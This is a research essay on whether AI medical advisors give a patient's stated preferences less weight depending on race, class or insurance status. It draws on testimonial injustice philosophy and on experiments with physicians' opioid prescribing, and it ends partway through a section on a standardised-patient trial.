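# Do AI advisors give a stated preference less weight depending on who states it?

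## The question and why existing tests do not answer it

An AI advisor is a language model that recommends a course of action to a person, or to a professional acting for that person. In medicine, both patients and clinicians consult such systems. Medical advice depends partly on facts about the illness and partly on the patient's stated preference, meaning what the patient says they want or value in the decision. Researchers have often tested whether a model's advice changes with a patient's race or income, and occasionally whether it changes with the patient's wishes. These tests leave open whether a model gives the same wishes less weight when the patient is poor, Black, publicly insured or uninsured.

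Suppose two patients have the same cancer, at the same stage, and are on the same chemotherapy. Each tells an AI advisor that quality of life matters more to them than length of life, and adds, "I prefer fewer burdensome side effects." *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) used that wording to test how language models respond to patients' values. The two medical records are identical except for the payer field, which reads "private insurance" for one patient and "Medicaid" for the other. Suppose also that the advisor would recommend the full course of chemotherapy to both patients if neither stated a preference, but that when both do, it recommends a gentler regimen to the privately insured patient and still recommends the full course to the patient on Medicaid.

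The payer field carries this much information because of how the United States pays for health care. Most people with private insurance get it through an employer, and some buy it themselves. The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid, a public programme mainly for people with low incomes and some people with disabilities. Uninsured people owe the bill themselves unless a hospital or a charity absorbs it. Since most people qualify for Medicaid by having little money, the word "Medicaid" in a record suggests something about income as well as coverage. That makes it an identity cue, meaning anything in a text that signals race, class or insurance status. Labels such as "Black woman", names and occupations are also identity cues. But insurance plans differ in what they cover, so an advisor may also have sound reasons to take the payer field into account.

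### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The case of the two cancer patients involves three questions: whether a person's identity changes the advice, whether a stated preference changes the advice, and whether identity changes how much the preference counts. Each question requires a different comparison.

A researcher can test whether identity changes the advice by comparing the model's default recommendations for the two patients, meaning what it advises before either has said what they want. The researcher can then test whether a preference changes the advice by adding the sentence about side effects for one patient and measuring how far the recommendation moves, which is the model's responsiveness. Testing whether identity changes how much the preference counts requires measuring responsiveness for each patient and comparing the two. If the same sentence moves the advice less for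 one patient than for the other, the difference is a discount. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor (the preference) depends on another (the identity cue).

Answering the first two questions well does not answer the last, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two models, A and B, score each recommendation from 1 (the most conservative treatment) to 5 (the most aggressive).

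| Model and patient | No preference stated | Preference for fewer side effects | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, private insurance | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model A, Medicaid | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B, private insurance | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Model B, Medicaid | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Models A and B differ only in how they treat a privately insured patient who states a preference, so only a test of that combination can distinguish them. Model A moves its recommendation one point for every patient who states the preference. Model B moves three points for the privately insured patient and one for the patient on Medicaid, which is a discount of two points. Comparing default recommendations does not reveal this discount, because the gap between the patients is one point in both models. Adding the preference only for patients on Medicaid does not reveal it either, because both models then move one point.

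Finding no effect of identity does not rule out a discount either. A model could give every patient the same default recommendation, then move two points when one patient states a preference and not at all when another does. Model A, by contrast, has no discount, although its default recommendations for the two patients differ by one point. That gap may well be a fault, but it has nothing to do with how the model weighs what patients want.

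### Who uses AI advisors for health

The question matters more because many people, across income groups, ask language models about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. It also found that 19% had used AI to understand and compare treatment options for their physical health, a use where a preference ought to affect the answer. In a second poll, of 2,480 adults in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% were using AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The share was about three in ten across income groups.

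In the earlier KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had sought mental health advice from AI, compared with 14% of insured adults, but for physical health there was no difference by insurance or by race. Texas 2036, a policy organisation, uses the same poll to put the figures for both kinds of advice combined at 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults. Age may explain some of that gap, since younger adults are more likely to lack insurance and to use AI for their health. Among AI health users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% told KFF that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for turning to AI, compared with 19% of all AI health users. Many people act on the advice without a second opinion. Only 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who asked about their mental health followed up with a professional.

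The companies' own counts are larger because they are not confined to a sample of Americans. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published earlier in the year, reports nearly 600,000 health-related messages a week from underserved rural communities in the United States, and nearly 2 million a week about health insurance, including claims, eligibility and coverage. People who ask whether they are eligible for a plan often reveal what coverage they have, so an identity cue can enter a conversation without any medical record.

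People are also bringing medical records into these conversations. In July 2026 OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records to ChatGPT, which can then draw on them "alongside the goals and context you share". In a KFF survey before that launch, 13% of all adults said they had put personal medical information into an AI tool. When such a record names the payer, the model receives the stated preference and the identity cue together, as with the two cancer patients.

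A patient's wishes can also reach a model through a clinician. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. That figure covers all kinds of AI. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a later survey in which more than half of physicians reported using AI daily, though the survey came from Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to doctors.

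Better evidence on what clinicians ask comes from OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that, in a study of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, the platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of their queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management. A clinician asking about treatment may include the patient's wishes, the patient's insurance, both or neither, and a count of queries by topic does not separate those cases.

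### What existing studies vary, and what they hold fixed

Most of the relevant research uses vignettes, short written or filmed cases in which the researcher varies some details and holds the rest fixed. An audit study varies only the person's identity and compares the outcomes of the matched cases. Economists developed the method with job applications, sending employers identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names. The method is easy to apply to language models. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models the same pain cases under eight patient identities, four races by two sexes, and changed nothing else in the prompt. They also measured the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. A difference between patients that is no larger than the noise floor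 is not evidence of bias.

Audits of this kind disagree about whether identity changes the advice. According to *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases and found medically unsupported differences by race, housing and income, among other things. Young and Matthews found no difference that survived correction across their full set of comparisons. More important for the present question, Young and Matthews review earlier audits of pain care, emergency triage, diagnosis and psychiatry, and none of these, as they describe them, varies what the patient wants. Their own pilot included a patient's pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, but they left it out of the main experiments. A pain rating describes a symptom rather than a preference, and a patient who rates their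 pain at 9 may want either more medication or less.

Basu varied the patients' stated preferences instead, and says explicitly that the design does not vary their identity. The study gave four models two cases, each with one of twelve preference statements or with none. All four models changed their recommendations, by an average of 0.13 to 0.27 of the largest possible shift. Both cases came from notes on Medicaid patients, so the study has no privately insured patient for comparison.

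In the table of invented models, identity audits cover the column with no stated preference, and Basu's study covers the Medicaid row. Neither covers the privately insured patient who states a preference, which is the case where Model A and Model B differ. Researchers tested the other combinations on different models, with different illnesses and scoring methods, so subtracting one study's numbers from another's would not measure a discount.

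Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the medical index PubMed, repeated in December 2026, found no study that independently varies both a stated preference and the speaker's race, class or insurance. The searches did not cover the broader literature on whether language models defer more to some users than to others, so such a study may exist there under another description.

Two studies come close to answering the question. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 real cases of unburst brain aneurysms, which doctors can either watch or operate on. Each case was presented in four framings, producing 804 answers. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, all three models gave a definite recommendation in every case. When the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about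 treatment, Claude gave no definite recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases. All three models also recommended surgical clipping much less often when the account was in the first person. So the way a patient speaks can change the advice even when the clinical facts are the same. However, the study compared voice and emotion, not race, class or insurance, and anxiety about an operation is not quite the same as a preference against having one.

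*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (October 2026) comes nearest to a crossed test. It varies the identity of a person who reports some information and examines how models use the report. At the widest gap, models declined to judge a reporter described as Black 46% of the time and one described as white 9% of the time. When they did give a judgment, they trusted the Black reporter slightly more, so the trust scores alone would not have revealed the larger effect. The identity cue changed how models used someone's words, which is close to a discount. But those words were a factual report, which can be true or false, while a patient who wants fewer side effects is making no claim about the world that an advisor could check. A model that disbelieves some speakers would not necessarily give their wishes less weight. Miranda Fricker's theory of testimonial injustice,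 the philosophical account of such cases, also starts from speakers whom prejudiced hearers fail to believe.

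## Testimonial injustice and whether it covers preferences

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything one person tells another as true, in court or elsewhere. People get much of their knowledge this way, so they have to judge how far to believe a speaker. Miranda Fricker argues that prejudice can distort this judgement in a way that wrongs the speaker, and she calls this wrong testimonial injustice. The theory applies well to a patient's report of pain but less easily to a patient's stated preference, because a hearer can fully believe that the patient has the preference and still give it no weight.

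### Fricker's account

*Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of *Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2007), starts from an ordinary exchange in which a hearer judges how credible a speaker is. The hearer has a duty to match that judgement to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Hearers usually have to judge on the spot, so they rely on stereotypes. Some of these are helpful, such as the belief that pharmacists know about drug doses, but others are prejudiced. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker regards the judgement as a type of perception, so a prejudiced hearer may see the speaker as unreliable without reasoning from the stereotype or even believing it.

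If the stereotype works against the speaker, the hearer believes the speaker less than the evidence warrants, which is called a credibility deficit. The hearer may miss out on knowledge, and also wrongs the speaker as a knower, meaning someone able to know things and pass them on. Fricker thinks prejudice seldom makes people reject a plausible statement outright. More often it lowers the speaker's credibility somewhat, sometimes enough to take it below the threshold for belief. In an AI advisor, a small deficit might likewise leave an easy recommendation unchanged and reverse a close one.

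Fricker's central case comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial in Alabama in 1935 for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors really do disbelieve Robinson, rather than convicting a man they privately think is innocent, which is why Finch ends his speech by murmuring, "In the name of God, believe him." One truthful answer does Robinson particular harm. When the prosecutor asks why he did unpaid chores for Ewell, he says he felt sorry for her. The jurors cannot accept a Black man's pity for a white girl, and they trust him less for it, though they would probably have thought a white neighbour kind for saying the same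 thing.

Fricker calls Robinson's case systematic because racial prejudice affects him in every part of life, including work, law and politics. If a journal's referees dismiss anyone who uses a certain research method, they may do a scientist a real injustice, but it is incidental because nobody will refuse that scientist a job or a house over the method. Prejudice based on race or class is clearly systematic. Insurance status is harder to classify. Prejudice against Medicaid patients might operate only in clinics, but most people on Medicaid have low incomes, and prejudice against poor people extends beyond clinics.

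Fricker argues that a credibility deficit caused by innocent error is not a testimonial injustice. She imagines a philosopher who looks up a fellow academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department, but when he criticises a theory in ethics, the philosopher gives his opinion less credit than she would give a fellow ethicist's. Fricker reaches the same verdict even if the philosopher searched carelessly, because she sees no ethical fault in that kind of carelessness, though she accepts that others may prefer to call it a weak form of injustice. Similarly, suppose a clerk merges two files, so that a patient's record wrongly lists dementia, and an AI advisor therefore gives her wishes little weight. The mistake could harm her seriously, but on Fricker's account it is not a testimonial injustice.

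### Why patients are exposed to it

*Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Carel and Kidd, 2014) applies the theory to people who are ill. It opens with a scene Carel watched in a British hospital, where a doctor was stitching a woman who had just given birth. She told him it really hurt and asked whether he was using anaesthetic. He said there was no need, because he had nearly finished.

Carel and Kidd argue that clinicians often presume patients to be confused, overemotional or unstable simply because they are ill. Clinicians may then ignore what a patient says, listen kindly without treating it as information, or accept it as useful but leave all the interpretation to professionals. Carel and Kidd quote the memoir of Elyn Saks, who went to an emergency room with a brain haemorrhage. When the staff discovered her psychiatric history, they stopped investigating and sent her home, although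 a companion who had seen her psychotic insisted that this was different.

Part of the explanation is that professionals have the authority to decide which statements count as evidence, in what form, and when the discussion is over. Patients may lack the medical vocabulary, and busy clinicians favour measurements over stories. The problem can also reinforce itself, since a patient whom nobody listens to may become upset or hesitant and so look like the unreliable witness the clinician expected. Carel and Kidd accept that doctors deserve much of their authority, for example when interpreting a CT scan, but not when deciding whether a patient should die in hospital or at home.

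That last example is a preference, and Carel and Kidd include patients who state "their priorities and preferences" among those who suffer the injustice. But most of their cases concern pain, symptoms or diagnosis, and they do not explain how a credibility deficit would apply to a wish. Their evidence comes from memoirs, historical episodes and replies from a patient mailing list. It shows that clinicians are sometimes badly dismissive of patients, but not how often, or how often prejudice is the cause. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen argue in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* that researchers who brought Fricker's framework into medicine have largely overlooked the problems with doing so.

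Both patients in the earlier example have cancer, so a prejudice against ill people would make an AI advisor less responsive to both of them equally. The advisor would give one patient's preference less weight than the other's only if race, class or insurance further reduced its responsiveness to that patient.

### A preference is more than a report

The case against giving a statement less weight because of who makes it is in one respect stronger for preferences than for symptoms, because the hearer has fewer legitimate grounds for doubt. A patient who says that the pain began on Tuesday may be lying or mistaken, and a clinician can compare the statement with a scan, a chart or a relative's account. There is very little to compare "I value comfort over time" with, and the patient is normally the best authority on whether it is true. People do misjudge what they will want later, and some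 say what their families hope to hear, but having more money or better insurance does not improve anyone's knowledge of their own values.

A patient who states a preference, unlike one who reports a symptom, is also asking the advisor to act on it. Fricker's theory covers whether the advisor believes the patient. If prejudice leads an advisor to doubt that a patient really wants comfort, that is an ordinary credibility deficit. If the advisor believes the patient but recommends the full course of chemotherapy anyway, the fault is a different one, though one could stretch the word "credibility" to cover both. Evidence that the patient is sincere might correct the doubt, but it would not help a patient whom the advisor already believes.

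Philosophers have begun to extend testimonial injustice beyond assertions. In *Testimonial Injustice But With Questions*, Whitcomb (2026) takes steps towards a theory that covers people who ask questions. The most useful extension for preferences is work on how listeners can turn one kind of speech into another.

### How an advisor can discount a preference

An advisor may doubt that a preference is sincere, informed or stable, or it may accept the preference but give it little weight. The cases below are invented, and in each the advisor is assumed to give the same words full weight when a white or well-insured patient says them.

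An uninsured man with severe arthritis says he would rather try exercise and injections than have his knee replaced. The advisor infers that he really wants the operation and is worried about the bill. The inference could be right, but instead of asking him, the advisor recommends surgery with a payment plan. To test whether doubt about his sincerity explains the recommendation, a researcher could ask the advisor how likely it is that the man means what he says, then ask the same about an insured man. The researcher could also add to both cases that a charity will pay the whole cost, which removes the suspected motive and should shrink the difference between the two men.

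Doubts about understanding would show up differently in the advice. The woman on Medicaid who wants fewer side effects from chemotherapy might receive a second explanation of how the full course could extend her life, followed by the same recommendation, because the advisor presumes she does not know what she would be giving up. The researcher could test for this by adding a sentence in which each patient correctly states how much time they might lose by choosing the gentler regimen. If the advice then moves toward the stated preference for the woman on Medicaid but hardly changes for the privately insured patient, the presumption explains at least part of the lower weight given to her preference.

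Sometimes an advisor accepts that a wish is sincere and informed but expects it to pass. For example, a man who has just learned that his kidneys are failing says he does not want dialysis, and the advisor attributes this to shock. Waiting a week may be good care for any such patient, but if only a poor man has to wait and a rich man does not, the advisor is giving the poor man's wish less weight. The advisor may refer him to a psychiatrist or suggest talking again later, without recommending for or against dialysis. Claude sometimes gave answers of this kind in the aneurysm study, and a scoring method that leaves them out would miss this discount. To make shock a less likely explanation, a researcher could write a version of the case in which the man has said the same thing at three visits over six months.

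The remaining possibility is that the advisor believes the patient but does not treat the words as a reason to change the advice. *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (Kukla, 2014) offers a way to understand this. People use words to give orders, make promises and refuse offers as well as to state facts. Other people's responses, called uptake, partly determine which of these acts a speaker succeeds in performing. Kukla calls it discursive injustice when members of a disadvantaged group are entitled to perform one kind of speech act, but other people's responses systematically turn it into another that leaves them with less power.

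Townsend's *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities* retells Kukla's example of Celia, a woman who manages a factory floor where most of the workers are men. Her job gives her the authority to issue orders, and she words them as orders, but the workers treat them as requests that they may grant or refuse. They think her ungrateful when she does not thank them. Townsend describes a similar case at Uluru, the sandstone monolith in central Australia. The Anangu, its legally recognised owners, told visitors not to climb it, but tour operators presented climbing as a personal choice until the climb closed in 2019. A speaker's race can have the same effect in an emergency. *The Pragmatics of Linguistic Injustice* (2018), a University of Sheffield thesis, examines why police may not take a restrained Black man's "I can't breathe" as a plea for medical help.

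Suppose a woman on Medicaid with advanced lung disease says she does not want to go back on a ventilator. An adult who understands the decision can refuse treatment, so her refusal should rule out the ventilator. The advisor notes that she "values comfort" but recommends ventilation if her breathing gets worse. If a researcher asked the advisor about her wish, it might repeat it accurately and rate it as sincere, informed and settled. The researcher could then detect the discount only by comparing the recommendation with the one for a privately insured woman who used the same words, not by asking whether the advisor trusts her.

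Refusals are the clearest cases of this kind because patients have a right to refuse a treatment but no general right to demand one. "I prefer fewer burdensome side effects" is weaker than a refusal. It should count as a reason in choosing a treatment, though it does not settle the choice. An advisor that treats it as background information, like the patient's occupation, gives it too little weight.

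In *Explaining Injustice in Speech*, Ayala also uses Kukla's idea to explain some apparent cases of disbelief. A non-native English speaker makes a point at an academic talk and nobody takes it up. Later a native speaker makes the same point and a lively discussion follows. On Ayala's analysis, the audience may never have considered whether the first speaker was right, because they treated the remark as a plea to join the conversation. If so, a low trust score and an ignored preference may sometimes have the same cause.

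An advisor can also fail a patient by not trying to find out what the patient means. In *Epistemic Injustice and Chronic Pain Reports*, de Souza Campos and De Luca-Noronha (2025) call this failure inquisitive inertia and argue that the usual focus on testimonial injustice overlooks it. They write about clinicians and chronic pain, but the idea also applies to AI advisors. A model might ask a privately insured patient which side effects worry her most, but give a patient on Medicaid a generic answer straight away. A test that requires a single recommendation in response to a single prompt would not detect this difference.

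### When a hearer believes too much

Prejudice can raise a speaker's credibility as well as lower it. Fricker does not count this excess as testimonial injustice because it usually benefits the speaker and, in her view, does not insult anyone as a knower. She also holds that credibility, unlike money, is not in limited supply, so there is no puzzle about how to share it fairly. She makes one exception, for a member of a ruling elite whom everyone flatters from childhood until he is too arrogant to learn. The flattery wrongs him over a lifetime, although no single instance does. Other definitions are wider. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) includes any level of credibility "different from what's appropriate" because of prejudice, which would cover excess too.

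Medina (2011) argues in *The Relevance of Credibility Excess in a Proportional View of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker separates credibility excess from credibility deficit too sharply, because people judge credibility by comparison. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jurors who believed Tom Robinson too little also believed his white accusers too much. Fricker herself describes the trial as a zero-sum contest between his word and Ewell's.

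An AI advisor usually deals with one patient at a time, so believing one too readily takes nothing directly from another. Medina's point still affects how to read a result, because the two-point discount in the invented example does not show which patient Model B treated badly. The model may have given the Medicaid patient's preference too little weight, or it may have given the privately insured patient's too much and dropped a useful treatment because of one mild sentence. To tell which, a researcher needs an independent judgement of how much the preference should change the advice.

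Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues that giving someone too much credibility can also wrong them. Hearers may credit a person with knowledge they imagine everyone in her group has, or treat her as a spokesperson for the group. Suppose a Black woman with cancer says she wants every treatment that might extend her life. If an AI advisor's default recommendation already reflects an assumption that Black patients want this, her statement will barely change it. A test using only that preference would suggest that the advisor had discounted it, although she got what she asked for. A Black woman who asks for comfort is at greater risk, because her wish does not fit the assumption. Researchers can separate these cases by testing every patient with a preference for comfort in one run and for longer life in another.

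### Whether a language model can commit the injustice

Fricker wrote about people. The argument for extending her theory to an AI advisor runs as follows:

1. An AI advisor takes in a patient's statements and gives them more or less weight in its recommendation.
2. The weight should depend on the evidence for the statement and on the patient's authority over its subject.
3. With the words and the evidence held fixed, the advisor gives some patients' statements less weight because of an identity cue.
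4. This happens because of identity prejudice.
5. Giving a statement less weight because of identity prejudice wrongs the speaker as a knower.
6. So the advisor commits a testimonial injustice.

An AI advisor plausibly does part of a hearer's job, since Basu found that recommendations change when patients state their values. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, makes a stronger claim about the related case of models as speakers, arguing that people already treat chatbots' answers as testimony, because they dispute those answers and accept corrections. It does not follow that a model can listen as a juror can.

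Experiments could show whether identity cues reduce the weight of a preference, but the searches described earlier found none that had tested this. The harder philosophical problem is prejudice. McWilliams points out in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker considers every instance of testimonial injustice ethically as well as epistemically culpable. A critic can reply that a language model has learned patterns from text and has no contempt for poor people and no conscience to neglect. On this view, its mistakes are like the philosopher's careless web search, which was bad and avoidable but not unjust.

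One answer is that the injustice lies in the effect. Ayala argues that conventions can produce injustice in speech even when nobody's mind is biased. She imagines a planet where everyone believes that saying "no" is enough to refuse a sexual approach. In practice, members of one group must also move their antennae as they say it, or nobody takes it as a refusal. Listeners apply this unjust convention skillfully, but they do not know they follow it and need not dislike the group. A model trained to predict human text could learn such conventions too, including ones that nobody has written down.

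Fricker partly agrees with Ayala. She accepts that social power can work through shared images of a group that nobody consciously believes, and even when no particular person exercises it. But her definition of testimonial injustice still places the prejudice in the hearer. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, whose account Petruzella uses, replaces the requirement that the speaker suffer harm with a requirement that the hearer fail in an obligation. He still requires the lowered credibility to manifest an identity prejudice, so his account does not support the argument about models.

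Another answer concerns training, where people make choices that later affect a model's behaviour. Suppose clinicians had often overridden the wishes of patients on Medicaid. In records of those decisions, the patients' wishes would poorly predict their treatment, and a model trained on the records could learn to give such wishes little weight. The pattern it learned would be accurate about past care but a bad rule for advice. Goldberg's "doctrine of contaminated evidence", as Petruzella reports it, forbids relying on evidence whose standing depends on the prejudice at issue.

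Developers also choose which text to leave out. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters that remove unwanted text before training and three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The audit covered gender and region of origin, but not race, class or insurance. It also examined text about groups rather than how a finished model treats a patient's wishes. Still, it shows that a routine decision about data can affect groups unequally without anyone intending it.

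In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) argues that the injustice arises when a system is deployed. US states monitor prescriptions of controlled drugs, and some use software that scores each patient's risk of misusing opioids. In July 2020, a hospital discharged a patient named Kathryn because of her score, although she was still in a precarious condition. Pharmacies then refused to serve her. She knew that she had never misused drugs, but she could not overturn the score by saying so. Pozzi argues that clinicians treat these scores as markers of trustworthiness, which they use to judge whom to believe. The scores draw on information such as criminal history, which disadvantages groups that the police watch more closely. The company that owns the software does not reveal how it weights each item.

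Kathryn's doctor need not have been prejudiced for this to happen. Pozzi quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who writes that institutions can exclude people's testimony "without anyone having to decide to do so". A colleague may correct one doctor's bias, but a patient can face the same score at the hospital and the pharmacy. Pozzi may understate how much freedom doctors have. Pozzi reports that only 13 states required clinicians to consult the records, and that the scores were meant to start a conversation with the patient. But Pozzi also cites a study in which clinicians reported refusing to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable.

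The opioid software affects how much a doctor believes what a patient says, though it never receives the patient's words. An AI advisor can influence a clinician in the same way, and it can also give the patient's words less weight itself. If many clinicians consult the same few models, a patient who seeks a second opinion may have their words discounted in the same way.

Ayala and Pozzi make a good case that patients can suffer this kind of injustice without any prejudice in the system that advises them. It is harder to conclude that the model is the wrongdoer, at least on Fricker's terms. Responsibility belongs more naturally to the people who chose the training data, released the advisor without testing whether it gives some patients' wishes less weight, or told clinicians to rely on it. Their mistake may be innocent at first, but they cannot plead innocent error if they leave the advisor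 in use after someone has shown them the problem.

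## What happened when different patients made the same request to clinicians

The worry that a language model could learn from past medical decisions to discount patients' wishes assumes that clinicians have discounted them. Researchers have tested clinicians with filmed and written cases and with actors in real clinics. They have also compared dying patients' wishes with the care they received. None of the three main experiments found that speaking up had less effect when the patient was Black, though two were too small to rule this out. Among dying patients, stated wishes predicted care much better for white patients than for Black patients.

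### Filmed patients who asked for a drug by name

An experiment by McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) is the closest human equivalent of a test that independently varies a stated preference and the identity of the person stating it. They showed each of 192 primary care physicians from six US states films of two patients, one with symptoms that strongly suggested sciatica (nerve pain running from the lower back down the leg) and one with knee arthritis. Half of the sciatica patients asked for oxycodone, a strong opioid, and half of the knee patients asked for Celebrex, a brand-name anti-inflammatory. The others asked only for something to help with the pain.

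*Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team made the films. The actors were a white, a Black and a Hispanic man, and a white, a Black and a Hispanic woman. Each actor appeared both as a truck driver and as a sales representative, dressed to match, and made the specific request in some films and the general one in others. This produced 24 versions of each case, and eight physicians saw each version. Because race, sex, class and request varied independently, the team could check whether the same request influenced physicians as much when it came from a Black truck driver as when it came from a white sales representative.

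| What physicians did | Specific request | General request |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed Celebrex for the knee | 53% | 24% |
| Prescribed oxycodone for sciatica | 20% | 1% |
| Prescribed any opioid for sciatica | 66% | 55% |
| Listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis for sciatica | 21% | 3% |

All of these differences except the one for any opioid were statistically significant, so the physicians did respond to requests. McKinlay and colleagues detected no effect of any patient characteristic, including race, sex and class, on physicians' willingness to grant a request.

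The experiment could easily have missed such a difference, however, because only 32 physicians saw each combination of race and request. Asking for Celebrex raised prescribing by 29 percentage points overall. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a margin of error of about ±32 points for the difference in that effect between Black and white patients. So if the request had worked for white patients and done nothing for Black patients, the experiment might well not have shown it. For class, with 48 physicians in each combination of class and request, the margin is still about ±26 points. The oxycodone result is no more certain, since only 19 physicians granted that request.

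### When a request makes the doctor suspicious

Asking for oxycodone also made physicians suspicious. Of the 96 who heard the specific request, 20 listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 96 who heard the general one. The patient said that a spouse had some oxycodone left over from dental surgery, and that taking one had really worked. Besides stating a preference, the patient was giving evidence that the drug helped and admitting to taking someone else's prescription, which helps explain the suspicion. A patient who says "I prefer fewer burdensome side effects" gives a doctor no comparable reason for suspicion, so these results may not apply to preferences of that kind.

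The suspicious physicians were no less willing to prescribe. They prescribed oxycodone to 9% of the patients they suspected and 11% of the others, and some kind of opioid to 61% and 60%, respectively. Their trust in a patient didn't match the weight they gave the request. The reverse mismatch can occur when an advisor believes a patient but ignores the preference. Measuring only suspicion would have given a misleading picture of what the patients received.

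Unexpectedly, physicians also listed drug-seeking more often for white patients (20.3%) than for Black or Hispanic patients (7.8% each). Fischer and colleagues conclude that suspicion did not vary by race, because the difference fell just short of statistical significance after they adjusted for other factors (P = 0.06). The 23 drug-seeking diagnoses are too few to show whether the pattern is real, but the data don't support the idea that physicians trusted the Black patients less.

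The team then asked physicians who had heard the oxycodone request to explain their decisions. Drug-seeking came up in 52 of the 95 recorded interviews, but only two physicians concluded that it was the most likely explanation. Both had watched a white patient, and neither prescribed an opioid. Of the other 50 physicians, 34 said that the patient seemed truthful or that the story fitted. They pointed to the patient's tone, visible pain and missed work. One physician's reasons for believing a patient included "the statement that he was a vice president".

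That remark is a small example of what Fricker describes, a hearer using social position to judge credibility. It does not seem to reflect a general pattern in the experiment, where physicians suspected 10 of the 96 lower-status patients and 13 of the 96 higher-status ones. Tamayo-Sarver, Dawson and colleagues (2003) did find a small advantage for higher status in written cases (*The effect of race/ethnicity and desirable social characteristics on physicians' decisions*). When the case mentioned a high-prestige occupation and a regular primary care provider, opioid prescribing rose by 4% for migraine and 6% for back pain, while race had no effect. But a regular doctor can also follow up on a prescription, so status may not explain the whole increase. The study also measured what physicians did by default, so it does not show whether they would have weighed a request differently.

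### Demanding patients

In *Patient race and physicians' decisions to prescribe opioids*, Burgess, Crowley-Matoka and colleagues (2008) sent 382 randomly selected primary care physicians a written case about a man with chronic low back pain. Versions of the case varied the man's race (Black or white), whether his speech was "challenging" (which included demanding a specific narcotic and showing anger), and whether his manner was confident, dejected or angry. The physicians said whether they would move him to a higher dose or a stronger opioid.

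The effect of challenging speech depended on the patient's race. For white patients, 64.3% of physicians would increase treatment if the man was not challenging and 54.5% if he was. For Black patients, 55.1% would increase treatment if the man was not challenging, and significantly more would if he was. Challenging speech thus made physicians more likely to increase treatment for Black patients and, if anything, slightly less likely to do so for white patients, which is the opposite of what we would expect if physicians gave Black patients' words less weight.

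The undemanding Black man was about nine points less likely than the undemanding white man to get stronger treatment, so he may have had to insist on what the white man received without asking. Reporting only how far each patient's words moved the decision would miss this lower starting point and make it look as if physicians treated Black patients better. Physicians may have taken a Black man's pain seriously only once he pressed the point, or they may have given way to avoid a confrontation that might make them look prejudiced. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, or separate the effect of the demand from that of the anger, since the challenging patient showed both.

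### Actors in real clinics

Physicians who respond to a written or filmed case know that they are taking part in research and that no patient will take the medication they prescribe. The Social and Behavioral Influences trial avoided this by sending actors into ordinary clinics in New York, Indiana and Michigan. These actors are called standardised patients because they all learn the same role. The physicians had agreed to see two of them at some point, but did not know who they would be or when they would come.

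*The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* (Elias, Shields and colleagues, 2017) describes a design in which Black and white men, each trained for 50 hours, played a patient with lung cancer that had spread to his bones. The patient was in pain even though he was taking more than his prescribed dose of medication. In the "typical" version, he asked little and seemed satisfied with whatever the doctor told him. In the "activated" version, he brought a list of questions, interrupted at least once and expressed opinions. The trainers adjusted this version so that he did not come across as demanding, so he was quite different from the challenging patient in the written case.

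One of the activated patient's sample lines, "I really prefer to be comfortable at this point", is close to what the two cancer patients tell the AI advisor. But he also asked about addiction, his prognosis and his dose, so the trial tested assertiveness as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of that sentence.

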